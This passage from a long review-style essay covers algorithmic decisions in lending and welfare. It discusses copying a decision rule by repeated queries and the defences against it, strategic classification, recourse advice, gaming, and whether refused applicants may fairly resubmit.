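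A company that opens many accounts and fills them with invented profiles can collect the same information faster. It can then sell what it learns as a competing product or as coaching for applicants. The buyers may never probe the system themselves, so nothing in their histories would show that they had used a copy of its decision rule.

### Noise and less detailed answers

Random errors disrupt a search because each step relies on the ones before it. If each yes-or-no answer is right 90% of the time, a 20-step search finds the exact limit only when all 20 answers are right, which happens 12% of the time. A copier can ask each question five times and take the majority answer. This takes 100 queries and raises the success rate to 84% if the errors are independent. Noise therefore does most harm to people who don't retry, such as an honest applicant who applies once and has a 10% chance of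 getting a wrong decision.

Operators can add the noise to the explanations instead. One reason is to protect the people whose records trained the system. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies and describes attacks that use explanations to discover whether a person's record was in the training data, or to infer sensitive facts about them.

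Ezzeddine and colleagues added noise while training the program that generated the counterfactuals. On the consumer credit data, with 50 to 200 queries, the copy's agreement with the original model fell from 83–87% to 60–75%. On housing data, the copier sometimes did worse with noisy counterfactuals than with none. The noise also reduced the quality of the counterfactuals, though the researchers considered the loss acceptable. A lower-quality counterfactual can lead an applicant to pay off more debt than necessary or make a change that doesn't reverse the decision.

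Less detailed answers slow copying but don't prevent it. If a lender with ten features replaces exact scores with yes-or-no answers, the number of queries needed to copy its rule rises from 11 to about 200. This hurts applicants proportionally more, because a bare refusal hides how close they came. Rounding scores is a compromise. If the invented lender rounded to the nearest ten, the applicant with a score of 20 would know she was five to 15 points short, enough to judge whether trying again is realistic. A copier could still search for the places where the rounded score changes.

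Some changes to advice slow down copiers and help applicants. If the lender measures closeness by adding up the changes to each feature, instead of using ordinary distance, it can always find a closest passing profile that alters only one feature. "Pay off $5,000" is simpler to follow than a mixture of ten small adjustments, and it reveals less about the boundary. Lenders can also add a safety margin by advising a profile that would still pass if its figures moved slightly. Otto and colleagues found that, even when the copier knows the size of the margin, each such piece of advice reveals as much as advice without a margin only if it comes with a separate yes-or-no answer. But with ten features, that is only 11 pieces of advice and 11 decisions, so neither change would stop a determined copier.

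### Marking the advice

Watermarking is meant to prove copying after it happens rather than prevent it. In *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) slightly shift the numbers in each piece of advice before sending it, so that a model trained on the advice will later make unusually confident predictions for the marked versions. To test a suspect model, the original model's owner runs it on marked and unmarked versions of the same advice and checks whether its predicted probabilities differ by more than chance would explain.

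Guo and colleagues tried this on 1,800 copies, a third of which came from ordinary answers without any counterfactuals. The average F1 score, which combines the share of marked copies caught with the share of accusations that were correct, was about 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 1.00 on a cancer dataset to 0.52 on a credit dataset, depending partly on how the system generated its advice. Before the researchers added a correction, one test wrongly flagged 48 of 50 models that had never used the marked advice.

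On average, the mark makes the advice slightly worse for applicants. The share of advice that would reverse the decision fell by 1.3%, and the advised changes became 1.6% larger. The worst case was on home-equity loans, where one method's success rate fell from 100% to 94%, so six in 100 people who followed its advice exactly would fail again because of a mark meant to catch someone else.

A watermark works only if the owner can find the copy and obtain probabilities from it. The owner might be able to do this with a competitor's public service, but not with a copy that a coaching company keeps private. The mark also gives no evidence against someone who copied the rule from decisions or scores alone.

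### Limiting and monitoring queries

Rate limits work best when each answer reveals little. The present arXiv limit is two submissions a month for each author. At that rate, collecting the 200 yes-or-no answers needed to learn a ten-feature rule would take more than eight years with one account, but only a month with a hundred. No practical limit protects a linear rule that a single piece of advice can reveal, and strict limits delay people who are only correcting a mistake.

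Operators can try to detect copying by monitoring the queries themselves. Early attacks used random profiles. *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (2017) argues that such profiles look so unlike real cases that an operator should notice them even if many accounts send only ten each. An applicant aged 19 with 40 years of employment would stand out in the same way. The argument is weaker when copiers start from realistic examples.

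Newer monitors compare whole batches of queries with normal traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes one for language models that converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far a batch differs from past queries by honest users. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other and deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. A stricter threshold catches more copiers but also flags more honest people with unusual circumstances.

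*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) found that the effectiveness of monitoring varies widely with the type of attack and with how legitimate users behave, and that every approach must balance missed copiers against false alarms. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) separates monitoring from defences that alter the answers or examine the finished copy, because each needs a different measure of success. A monitor may flag most copying attempts, but only after the copier has collected enough answers to reproduce the decision rule.

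Copiers who spread their queries over many accounts are harder to catch. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), most deployed defences analyse one account at a time. The study considers populations in which as few as 0.5% of users are working together. At that level, even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 50 of 10,000 accounts belong to a copying scheme, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 45 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If the operator suspends every flagged account, more than two thirds of the suspended accounts will have had no part in the scheme.

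Looking for groups of similar accounts creates another kind of error, because honest people also coordinate. A legal aid office might submit 200 benefit claims in one week, using the same computers and template. To a monitor, that could look much like a company testing 200 invented families. The operator could ask the office to confirm who its clients are, which a company with invented families would find difficult, but real families would wait longer for their benefits during the check.

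## Changing the facts: recourse and manipulation

An applicant who knows the lender's rule, because the lender published it or she worked it out from earlier answers, can change the facts that go into it. The change may make her a safer borrower or only raise her score, and the lender often sees the same numbers either way. Research on strategic classification is mostly about how decision-makers can protect themselves from such changes, while research on recourse is about how to help people make them.

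### A rule that people respond to

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The decision-maker first announces a rule. Each person then changes their features only if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the easiest change that would secure it. Because the decision-maker knows how much effort and expense each change requires, it can predict these responses and choose a rule that will still be accurate after people respond. For example, the number of books in a child's home is a good predictor of success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents would soon buy books they didn't intend to read.

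Suppose a lender knows that people with a credit score of 600 or more are good risks, and sets its threshold there. Acceptance is worth 5 to every applicant, and applicants can use a trick that raises their score by 10 points for every 1 they spend, without affecting repayment. Reaching 600 is worthwhile for someone who starts at 570, because it costs 3, but not for someone who starts at 540, because it costs 6. If applicants who would only break even also use the trick, everyone who starts at 550 or above ends up with at least 600.

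The lender can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 650. Only people who started at 600 or more can reach it, so the lender again accepts exactly the people it wanted. But qualified people who started below 650 now also have to use the trick. The last column of the table assumes that qualified applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 800.

| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted | Cost to someone on 600 | Cost to someone on 620 | Average cost to qualified people |
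|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Those from 550 to 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 620 | Those from 570 to 599 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 650 | None | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* calls this average cost the social burden. It proves that if a lender becomes more accurate by raising its threshold above the one it would use if nobody responded, the burden always increases. The most accurate threshold, 650 here, puts the whole burden of preventing gaming on honest applicants, and the paper argues that lenders should usually choose a threshold between those two. It also notes that creditworthy Americans already open credit lines just to raise their scores.

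The burden can also fall unequally. If one group of applicants has to pay 2 for every 10 points, its members can afford to raise their scores by only 25 points. At a threshold of 650, the lender would then turn away qualified people from this group who start between 600 and 624, while accepting equally qualified people from the other group. According to the same study, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups widens as the lender becomes more accurate.

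Moving the threshold works whenever each profile can be given a difficulty score, and the difficulty of switching profiles is the new score minus the old one. For these cases, Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that comes as close as desired to the best possible rule. They tested it on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using assumptions about how hard it is to alter a message, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. They also proved that finding a near-best rule is NP-hard if the difficulty of switching can vary in any way between pairs of profiles, which means no fast method is known.

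Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), people have to estimate the rule from data. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the decision-maker can publish chances of acceptance instead of a sharp cut-off.

A more serious limitation for refused applicants is that the original model measures accuracy by the features people started with. Accepting someone who reaches 600 by paying off her debts therefore counts as a mistake, just like accepting someone who got there by a trick, and a threshold of 650 keeps both out.

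### Recourse, appeals and corrections

Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model by changing things she can act on. This differs from appealing a decision or correcting an error in the data. The applicant in the first example earns $50,000, owes $15,000 and scores 20 against a threshold of 30. If she thinks the lender misjudged those facts, she can appeal. If $5,000 of the debt belongs to someone with a similar name, she can have the record corrected, which raises her score to 30 without any change in her finances. If the debt is hers, she can pay off $5,000, which is recourse and leaves the same figures on her file as the correction would.

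These routes also need different information. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, point out that an explanation meant for contesting a decision has to show accurately how the system reached it. Advice on what to do next can leave out much of that reasoning, but it has to be right about what the person can change and what would happen if they did. A lender that sends one short letter for both purposes may serve neither well.

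Some people have no recourse. Suppose a lender gives one point each for a savings account, a retirement account and being at least 50 years old. If it requires two points, anyone who can open both accounts can get a loan. If it requires all three, a 30-year-old can only wait 20 years. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear rule offers recourse to everyone if it uses only features that people can act on and doesn't give everybody the same answer. If the rule includes a feature that people can't change, a stricter threshold can leave some of them without recourse, even if the rule is as accurate as possible.

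Ustun and colleagues' software searches the changes a person could make and either finds the smallest one that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists, typically in under a tenth of a second. That proof is useful because many other explanation methods can miss a change that does exist. But a change the software finds may be unrealistic. A rule that requires someone to raise her income from $50,000 to $1 million technically offers recourse, so an auditor also has to check the size of the changes.

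### Advice that raises the score but not the chance of repayment

Suppose people who manage money well tend to hold several credit accounts, and a lender's model has learned to give points for having several accounts. A refused applicant could gain the same points by paying off debt or by opening accounts she never uses. The arrows below show what each action causes.

```
paying off debt --> less debt --> higher score
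                        |
                        +-------> better chance of repaying

opening dummy accounts --> more accounts --> higher score
```

Unlike opening more accounts, paying off debt affects repayment. The number of accounts was a good predictor because careful borrowers happened to have more of them, but opening more doesn't make anyone careful. A counterfactual explanation is based only on the score, so if opening dummy accounts is the easier way to raise it, that will be the recommended change.

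Adding causal knowledge about the features doesn't necessarily solve this. The earlier example accounted for the link between salary and savings, but a method can get every link between features right without considering whether the borrower becomes more likely to repay. König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid and turns those people away. Cough drops would get a visitor past the model without making anyone safer, and both kinds of advice might include them.

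König and colleagues propose searching for the easiest action that has at least a user-set probability of producing a real improvement. In the hospital example, this rules out cough drops and leaves vaccination. If the full causal model is known, including how each factor affects the others, the method can estimate the effect of vaccination on one particular visitor. If it is known only which factors affect which others, the method estimates the average effect on similar people. They can be matched to the visitor on features that vaccination doesn't change, such as postcode, but not on symptoms.

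König and colleagues prefer to change the advice and leave the model as it is. They object to removing features that people can fake, because such features can be highly predictive and the model would be less accurate for everyone without them. However, a model trained before anyone received advice may not capture an individual's improvement, because it uses her new profile but not her old one. They therefore suggest judging the second application with a model that uses both profiles when the advice was tailored to the individual, though the original model is enough when the advice was based on similar people.

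The weak point of this approach is the causal knowledge it requires. Karimi and colleagues note that observational data alone can't establish which features cause which. Perhaps partly for that reason, the vast majority of the more than 50 papers they reviewed explain what profile would have succeeded, and few recommend actions based on their effects. A lender with the wrong causal diagram could confidently recommend burdensome changes that don't help people repay.

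### What happens when the lender retrains its model

Lenders update their models with new data, and if many people follow the same advice, that data will include their repayment records. Suppose a lender accepts any group in which at least 80% of people repay. Among 100 applicants with five or more accounts, 90 repay. Among 200 with fewer accounts, 100 repay, so the lender refuses them and advises them to open more accounts. If all 200 do so and borrow, and still only 100 of them repay, the repayment rate among people with five or more accounts falls to 190 out of 300, or 63%. After the next update, the lender refuses everyone in that group, including the original 100, who did nothing to game the model.

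This happens even if only 40 of the 200 open accounts. If half of those 40 are good borrowers, the repayment rate in the larger group falls to 110 out of 140, or 79%, which is below the lender's standard. If the lender had instead given advice that raised the 200 people's repayment rate to 90%, the updated model would still accept them.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) makes this a formal requirement. Advice is performatively valid if everyone the original model would accept after following it would also be accepted by the updated model, regardless of how much of the new data comes from people who followed advice.

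König and colleagues argue that if a lender's advice doesn't lead to real improvement, promising to honour it later commits the lender to accepting people it knows it has misjudged. Without the promise, applicants may spend months on changes that don't count under the next model. Advice that leads to real improvement avoids this conflict, because any accurate model's predictions will reflect the improvement.

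A lender can also take people's responses into account when it builds the model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulate a lender that scores applicants, advises them, observes the results and retrains, again and again. For a single action, the amount of effort they assume people put in comes to

effort = κ × points gained per unit of effort ÷ (2 × cost)

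where κ is a number for how strongly people respond, and the points include knock-on effects on other features. If the lender lowers the weight on the number of accounts, people put less effort into opening them. The aim is a stable model, meaning one that comes out the same when the lender retrains it on the behaviour it has caused.

Avasarala and colleagues tried this on an artificial loan dataset and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. With the Taiwanese data, full retraining settled within a few rounds. With the artificial data, it never settled when people responded strongly, although updating the model in small steps led to steadily smaller changes. The stable models had lower error than a model trained as if nobody would respond, and the gap widened as people responded more strongly.

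The study simulated borrowers' responses instead of observing real borrowers. The researchers estimated the strength of the causal links by regression on the same kind of observational data that Karimi and colleagues warn about. The mathematical guarantee that retraining will reach a stable model covers only extremely weak responses, far weaker than those at which retraining worked in the simulation. The results are therefore better evidence that ignoring people's responses has bad consequences than that a lender could reliably find a stable model.

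### When places are limited

Even honest improvement can fail if the number of places is fixed. This happened to the applicant who paid off her debt and found that the threshold had risen. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 places, and the 60 who miss out learn the lowest score that got in. If 30 of them raise their scores to that level, 70 people now meet the old threshold for the same 40 places, and most of the 30 are refused again because they aimed only for the old minimum.

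*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) simulated recourse among competing applicants, using four real datasets on income and credit and two artificial ones. Advising people to reach the old threshold made them put in effort but barely increased the share who got in, compared with doing nothing.

Giving refused applicants a higher target helps more of them get in later, but it requires more effort from them. In one test on Californian income data, Jabbari varied the limit on each person's effort, measured by how far their features moved. With a separate target for each person, raising this limit from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of refused applicants who later got in from 9.6% to 51.4%, while average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. At the highest limit, a single target for everybody achieved about the same success rate with an average effort of only 0.61.

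These success rates don't count the people who lose their places. With 40 places for every 100 applicants, if 51% of the 60 who missed out later succeed, they take about 31 places from people who were accepted the first time. Jabbari's simulation assumes that those people do nothing in response, which makes them easy to overtake. If they also followed advice, everyone could end up working harder for the same 40 places. The effort would then be worthwhile only if the improvements were valuable in themselves, as lower debt usually is.

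An adviser can reduce wasted effort by telling some people not to try. When Jabbari removed this selection in one artificial dataset, average effort rose from 0.148 to 0.223, but the share who got in rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. But selection can favor one group over another. In one test on US income data, where the system's objective didn't include equal treatment of men and women, the system advised 84% of eligible men and only 67% of eligible women to try again, and men's chances rose by about twice as much as women's.

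Each person also does better if others ignore the advice. On German credit data, 31.2% of refused applicants were accepted when everyone followed the advice, and 20.9% when a random half followed it. Halving the number of people who followed the advice preserved about two thirds of the successes, because those who followed it had fewer competitors.

### When an offer of recourse makes people worse off

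Apple runs a recourse scheme for its credit card, "Path to Apple Card", which invites some refused applicants to complete personal steps such as making payments on time and reducing debt. In *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, Olckers and Walsh (2026) quote an applicant who had four months to pay off a closed card and cut credit card debt from over $4,000 to under $670. In January 2024 Apple reported that more than 200,000 people had completed the programme and got a card.

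Olckers and Walsh ask why a lender would offer recourse, and to whom. In their model, the lender estimates the probability that an applicant will be profitable, then accepts her, refuses her or sets her a task. Completing the task makes any applicant more valuable to the lender. The task also helps the lender tell applicants apart, because profitable applicants find it easier on average and are more likely to finish.

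In the paper's worked example, a profitable customer earns the lender 1 and an unprofitable one loses it 1.5. Without recourse, the lender breaks even on applicants with a 60% chance of being profitable, so it accepts everyone at or above that threshold. Once the lender can set tasks, it does the following.

| Estimated chance of being profitable | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
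| Below 36.2% | Refused | Refused |
| 36.2% to 60% | Refused | Set a task |
| 60% to 66.1% | Accepted | Set a task |
| Above 66.1% | Accepted | Accepted |

Applicants in the second row gain a chance at the card. Those in the third row lose, because they would have got the card immediately and must now earn it.

Accepting an applicant with a 62% chance of being profitable outright earns the lender an average of 0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 1.5 = 0.05. With the example's costs, the lender's best task is so demanding that only about 23% of such applicants complete it. The lender earns more this way, about 0.13 on average, because those who finish are worth more to it and somewhat more likely to be profitable. But the applicant's chance of getting the card falls from 100% to about 23%.

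The size of this loss depends on numbers that Olckers and Walsh chose for illustration. The cost of the task includes a random part that can reach twice the value of the card, so most people give up. The model also has only one lender, while in practice an applicant at 62% might well find another that accepts her outright. But the basic incentive doesn't depend on those numbers. A lender offers recourse where it is profitable, and can therefore offer it to people it would otherwise have accepted. These losses won't appear in a study that looks only at refused applicants, though the gains will.

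Better tasks don't necessarily help applicants either. If a completed task becomes more valuable to the lender, the lender may make it harder. In the example, this happens to an applicant at 65%, while one at 60% gets an easier task.

### Many lenders, many borrowers

The models above mostly follow one decision-maker. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and borrowers that adapt to each other, where strategies become more common when they earn more than average. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers can apply as they are or pay to look better. Bad borrowers can pay 1 to fake their figures or 5 to improve, and a loan is worth 50 to any borrower.

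In the basic version, moderate lenders can't detect faking, and strict lenders refuse every bad borrower, even those who have improved. Bad borrowers therefore have no reason to improve. When half the borrowers are good, the population always ends up with strict lenders, bad borrowers who fake and are refused, and good borrowers who must do more than necessary to qualify.

Couto and colleagues then let strict lenders offer recourse, so that a bad borrower who follows their advice and improves gets a loan. A borrower who improves now gains 50 − 5 = 45 from any lender, while one who fakes gains 49 from a moderate lender and loses 1 with a strict one. Improving therefore has the higher expected gain when more than 8% of lenders are strict. From an even starting mix, all bad borrowers end up improving, but good borrowers still pay to satisfy the strict lenders, who make up about 65% of all lenders.

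If the population starts with more moderate lenders and more bad borrowers who improve, it cycles instead. When nearly all lenders are moderate, faking spreads. Lenders respond by becoming stricter, and bad borrowers go back to improving. Lenders then relax again because strict ones lose good customers. Good borrowers do better in this cycle because most lenders stay moderate and good borrowers no longer spend resources on looking better.

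The encouraging result depends on the assumption that strict lenders catch everyone who fakes, even after giving applicants advice on how to get accepted. If fakers could use that advice too, improving would lose much of its advantage. Couto and colleagues also found that lenders who adapt faster can face more gaming, so frequent retraining isn't always a remedy.

### Repeated tests and the cost of faking

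Repetition can make honest effort more attractive, because skills outlast many tricks. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who faces a series of tests. Passing moves her up a level, failing moves her down, and an unclear result leaves her where she is. She can study or cheat, and both count equally towards the result, but cheating takes less effort.

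If she took a single test, she would always cheat. Over many tests, part of what she learns for one is still there for the next, which lowers the real cost of learning to

long-run cost of improvement = (1 − βγ) × cost of improvement now

where β is how much she values the next period compared with this one, and γ is the share of her skill that she keeps. Suppose a unit of improvement costs 10 and a unit of cheating costs 4. If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.8, the long-run cost of improvement is 0.28 × 10 = 2.8, so honest effort can be the better choice. If she forgets half of what she learns each time, the cost is 5.5, and no sequence of tests will persuade her to study.

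The formula shows only when honesty is possible, and the tests must still be set at the right level. When people take the same test repeatedly, a high threshold leads them to cheat or give up. A low threshold can also encourage cheating if promotion makes people better, for example because a higher job teaches more. They can then cheat their way up and rely on learning afterwards. Huang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a well-chosen series of steps lets people reach any level by honest effort alone.

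A companion study, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), treats passing as partly random and compares people who never cheat with people who never improve. Small, steady increases in difficulty can make honesty the better strategy over time. Under other sequences of difficulty, cheating is the better strategy, and completely unqualified people reach very high levels.

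Both studies assume that a person has to cheat again for every test. That is realistic for someone who crams or copies answers, but someone with a forged certificate can reuse it in every later application with no further effort. Faking, like honest improvement, then takes less effort per application the more often someone applies, so the advantage of honest effort shrinks or disappears.

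## When repeated probing is legitimate and when it is gaming

Most repeat submissions are harder to classify than forging a certificate, which is gaming, or earning one, which isn't. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as strategic behaviour that is bad for society and gets people outcomes they don't merit. Under this definition, someone who uses knowledge of the system to become better qualified or to escape an unjustified refusal isn't gaming.

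### What makes a strategy gaming

Gaming is possible because decision-makers rely on proxies, measurable facts that stand in for what they want to know. A lender can't know whether an applicant will repay, so it looks at her income and debts. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that strategic behaviour becomes harmful when it makes a proxy less informative. The decision-maker must then either accept worse decisions or pay for more screening.

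Whether an action is gaming therefore depends on what the proxy is used to predict. Someone who pays off a credit card to raise her credit score probably becomes a safer borrower, even if the score was her only motive. Some employers also check credit, although Cofone and Strandburg note that there is little evidence that it predicts productivity. Paying off the card doesn't make her better at the job, so doing it to pass an employer's check is gaming, unless she was already a capable worker and passing corrects the employer's mistake in screening her out.

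Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing part of a system can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions hold. The proxy must be loose enough to exploit, people must be able to change the feature it relies on, and changing that feature must be worthwhile. The change must also improve the person's score on the proxy without making her more eligible or making the proxy a more accurate measure of her eligibility. Age fails the second condition because an applicant can't change it, and paying off debt fails the fourth because it makes her a safer borrower. Opening dummy accounts could meet all four conditions.

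A probe on its own isn't gaming under this definition, because it doesn't win the sender a favorable decision. It can still waste reviewers' time, and the sender can later use what it reveals for gaming. But an applicant who learns from a probe that she needs to pay off $5,000 of debt, and does so, has used that information to improve her finances.

The part about escaping an unjustified refusal is more controversial, because it can cover deception. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a court wants to release anyone who is unlikely to commit a violent crime, but its software predicts whether people will be rearrested for any reason. A defendant who is not violent but is addicted to drugs lies about the addiction, gets a lower risk score and is released, which is the outcome the court wanted. Cofone and Strandburg find the point easier to accept when job applicants alter their names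 to avoid racial or gender bias.

Somebody has to decide which refusals are unjustified, but both the decision-maker and the applicant have an interest in the answer. Cofone and Strandburg warn that institutions can exaggerate the danger of gaming to hide poor or biased systems. Most applicants who are refused can also think of a reason why the system was wrong.

Van den Boom (2026) takes a more radical view in *The right to game AI-systems*, arguing that gaming should count as a legitimate form of agency and resistance in areas such as insurance, health and welfare. The disagreement is partly about words, because van den Boom excludes malicious exploitation and mainly means that people should be able to understand a system and adjust their behaviour to it. A driver who learns that her insurer penalises hard braking and starts braking gently would be exercising this right, but she wouldn't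 be gaming by Cofone and Strandburg's definition. The views conflict over a driver who brakes gently only while the insurer is recording. She might have a reason to resist if the system is unfair or secretive, but that wouldn't make her a safer driver.

### Why people need a way to reverse decisions

People make plans that depend on institutions' decisions. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family, so being refused the loan upsets the whole plan. They cite a New Jersey study of people with suspended driving licences, in which 42% reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another.

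Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of friendship. A friend does someone favours now but would also help if circumstances changed, and people value that assurance as well as the favours. Similarly, people with recourse can reverse a bad decision and count on being able to reverse future ones, so they can make long-term plans. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reach the same conclusion from Kant's ethics, which bases human dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. *From Explanation to Recommendation* makes a related argument from the capability approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be.

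This argument supports dependable ways to change a decision. Rerunning an inconsistent system until it accepts isn't dependable, since someone who needs a car for a job can't plan around a 30% chance of getting the loan. So the case for recourse also counts against the randomness that makes reruns worth trying.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. They focus on hiring and lending, where the law often lets decision-makers choose their own criteria. They conclude that an arbitrary decision in these settings is best understood as one made by a method that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender that turns away a good borrower because its model is poor loses money. The borrower has a moral complaint on that ground alone only if the lender owes her a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, and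 Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does.

Creel and Hellman apply the same reasoning to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Two people are alike only with respect to some purpose, such as finding good borrowers, so treating them differently shows that the method serves its purpose badly. Creel and Hellman have already argued that this is not wrong in itself. They also assume that an algorithm gives the same result for the same inputs. Language models often don't, but that doesn't defeat the argument, because Creel and Hellman accept even a deliberate lottery if there is a reason for using one.

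They allow exceptions for employers that publish their criteria, who may owe something to people who relied on them, and for criminal justice, which has its own duties of accuracy. Benefit claims seem to be exceptions too, because the law defines who qualifies and a family that meets the rules is owed the benefit. A good borrower, by contrast, may have no right to a loan from any particular bank.

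Arbitrary decisions become more serious when one system, or several similar ones, controls most of the opportunities in a field. Suppose 1,000 people apply for work and ten are qualified. One model identifies all ten except Juan, and another identifies all ten except Alice. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, but if every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview anywhere. Creel and Hellman think the moral problem is this exclusion from a whole area of life, whether or not the model is arbitrary. Applying elsewhere therefore helps a wrongly rejected applicant only if the next employer's system makes different mistakes.

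### The argument from chance

Many people who are refused have a simpler thought, which is that if luck helped decide their case, they should be able to try their luck again. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The applicant has a claim to what she asked for, or at least to a decision on her merits.
2. Chance contributed to the refusal, so the same submission might have succeeded.
3. To the extent that chance caused it, the refusal doesn't show that her claim is weak.
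4. A claim that nobody has properly assessed still stands, and she may keep pressing it by honest means.
5. Sending the same submission again is an honest means.
6. So she may try again.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) provide some support for the third and fourth steps, though they don't defend reruns. They use the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness because of need, merit or desert. A claim still exists when someone else's is stronger or a decision-maker has overlooked it. They also argue that holding firmly to uncertain predictions is unfair to the people those predictions misjudge.

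The first step is strongest for the family that meets the benefit rules and weaker for the borrower, who may have no claim on this lender beyond what it has promised. The second step is true of fewer people than it seems, because most submissions get the same answer nearly every time. An applicant also rarely knows whether her case is one that varies.

Resubmitting can't undo some kinds of bad luck. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes between choices that developers make deliberately, by convention or arbitrarily. The random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training, is an arbitrary choice. An applicant is unlucky if a different seed would have produced an equally accurate model that accepted her. But the finished model may refuse her every time, so she needs a different model or a human reviewer.

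The third step depends on how much of the decision was luck. Luck played a large part in the NeurIPS experiment, but a rejection was still some evidence about the paper, though weak.

The fourth step fails when chance is part of a fair procedure. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney and the hospital tosses a coin. In Broome's view, the chance itself gives the loser a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim, so the hospital has already answered it even though luck decided the result. If only she knows that patients can ask for a second toss, her chance of getting the kidney rises from 50% to 75%. If both patients know, whoever loses the first toss asks for another, and each is back to 50%. The argument from chance therefore works better against accidental randomness than against an announced lottery.

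### Who pays for the second try

Even if every step holds, the argument is not enough to justify reruns. If luck makes refusals unreliable, it makes acceptances unreliable too, but people who are accepted don't ask for a redraw. Rerunning only refusals lets in unqualified people along with qualified ones. In the earlier example with independent errors, a second attempt let in 45 of each.

A refused person's feeling that the draw was unfair is also weak evidence that it was. In research on coin flips, reported in The Psychologist magazine in 2025, Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert suggest that even an illusory sense of control affects how fair people think an outcome is.

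One reply is that wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances don't always do equal harm. Refusing food assistance to an eligible family does more harm than paying an ineligible one for a few months, so an agency can reasonably recheck only its refusals. It can also choose to recheck some acceptances, since it can't expect accepted applicants to request this.

When wrongly rejecting an applicant is about as bad as wrongly approving one, the applicant can ask for a more reliable decision instead of another chance to be lucky. The hypothetical lender could run her application five times and follow the majority. This raises her chance of passing if her true score is above the threshold and lowers it if her true score is below. The possibility that she was rejected by chance justifies this request much better than it justifies rerunning the application until one answer is favourable.

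When places are limited, each extra attempt also reduces someone else's chance. Jain and colleagues propose lotteries in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If three people compete for one place in such a lottery and the one with the weakest claim enters twice, that person's chance rises and the other two people's chances fall.

| Applicant | Strength of claim | Chance with one entry each | Chance if Cara enters twice |
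|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 45% | 36% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 30% | 24% |
| Cara | 0.5 | 25% | 40% |

Cara now has the best chance although her claim is the weakest. The other two had a right to better odds than hers even though, as she could point out, neither had a guaranteed right to the place.

Other cases involve a loss of protection. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied the software that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 models of similar accuracy and found that two models picked at random agreed about an inmate 91% of the time. Most disagreements concerned inmates near the decision boundary. They propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score from any of the models, which they call a "built-in appeal". This has the same effect as letting every inmate apply to all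 78 models and keep the lowest score.

Singh and Castillo tested the lowest-score rule on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended. On average, their single models, trained without the extra search for equal error rates, wrongly flagged 43% of the people who did not reoffend and missed 17% of those who did. The rule wrongly flagged 28% and missed 31%, so about 200 fewer people were wrongly flagged and nearly 80 more reoffenders were missed. The software now in use misses 84% of reoffenders, so the rule would still catch far more of them.

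They defend the trade-off with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, because a wrong prediction can keep someone in prison. Few other settings have such a strong reason to favour the applicant. If a pilot with poor eyesight could resubmit her medical form until the system approved it, her passengers would bear the risk with no say in how many attempts she got.

A final objection is that people with more time and money retry more, as the SAT data showed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take this seriously but reply that recourse is already unequal. A rich person can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, and a well-connected one can call in a favour. They want to spread recourse more widely by letting family members, court-appointed representatives and others act for people who can't act for themselves, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses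 to pay for treatment.

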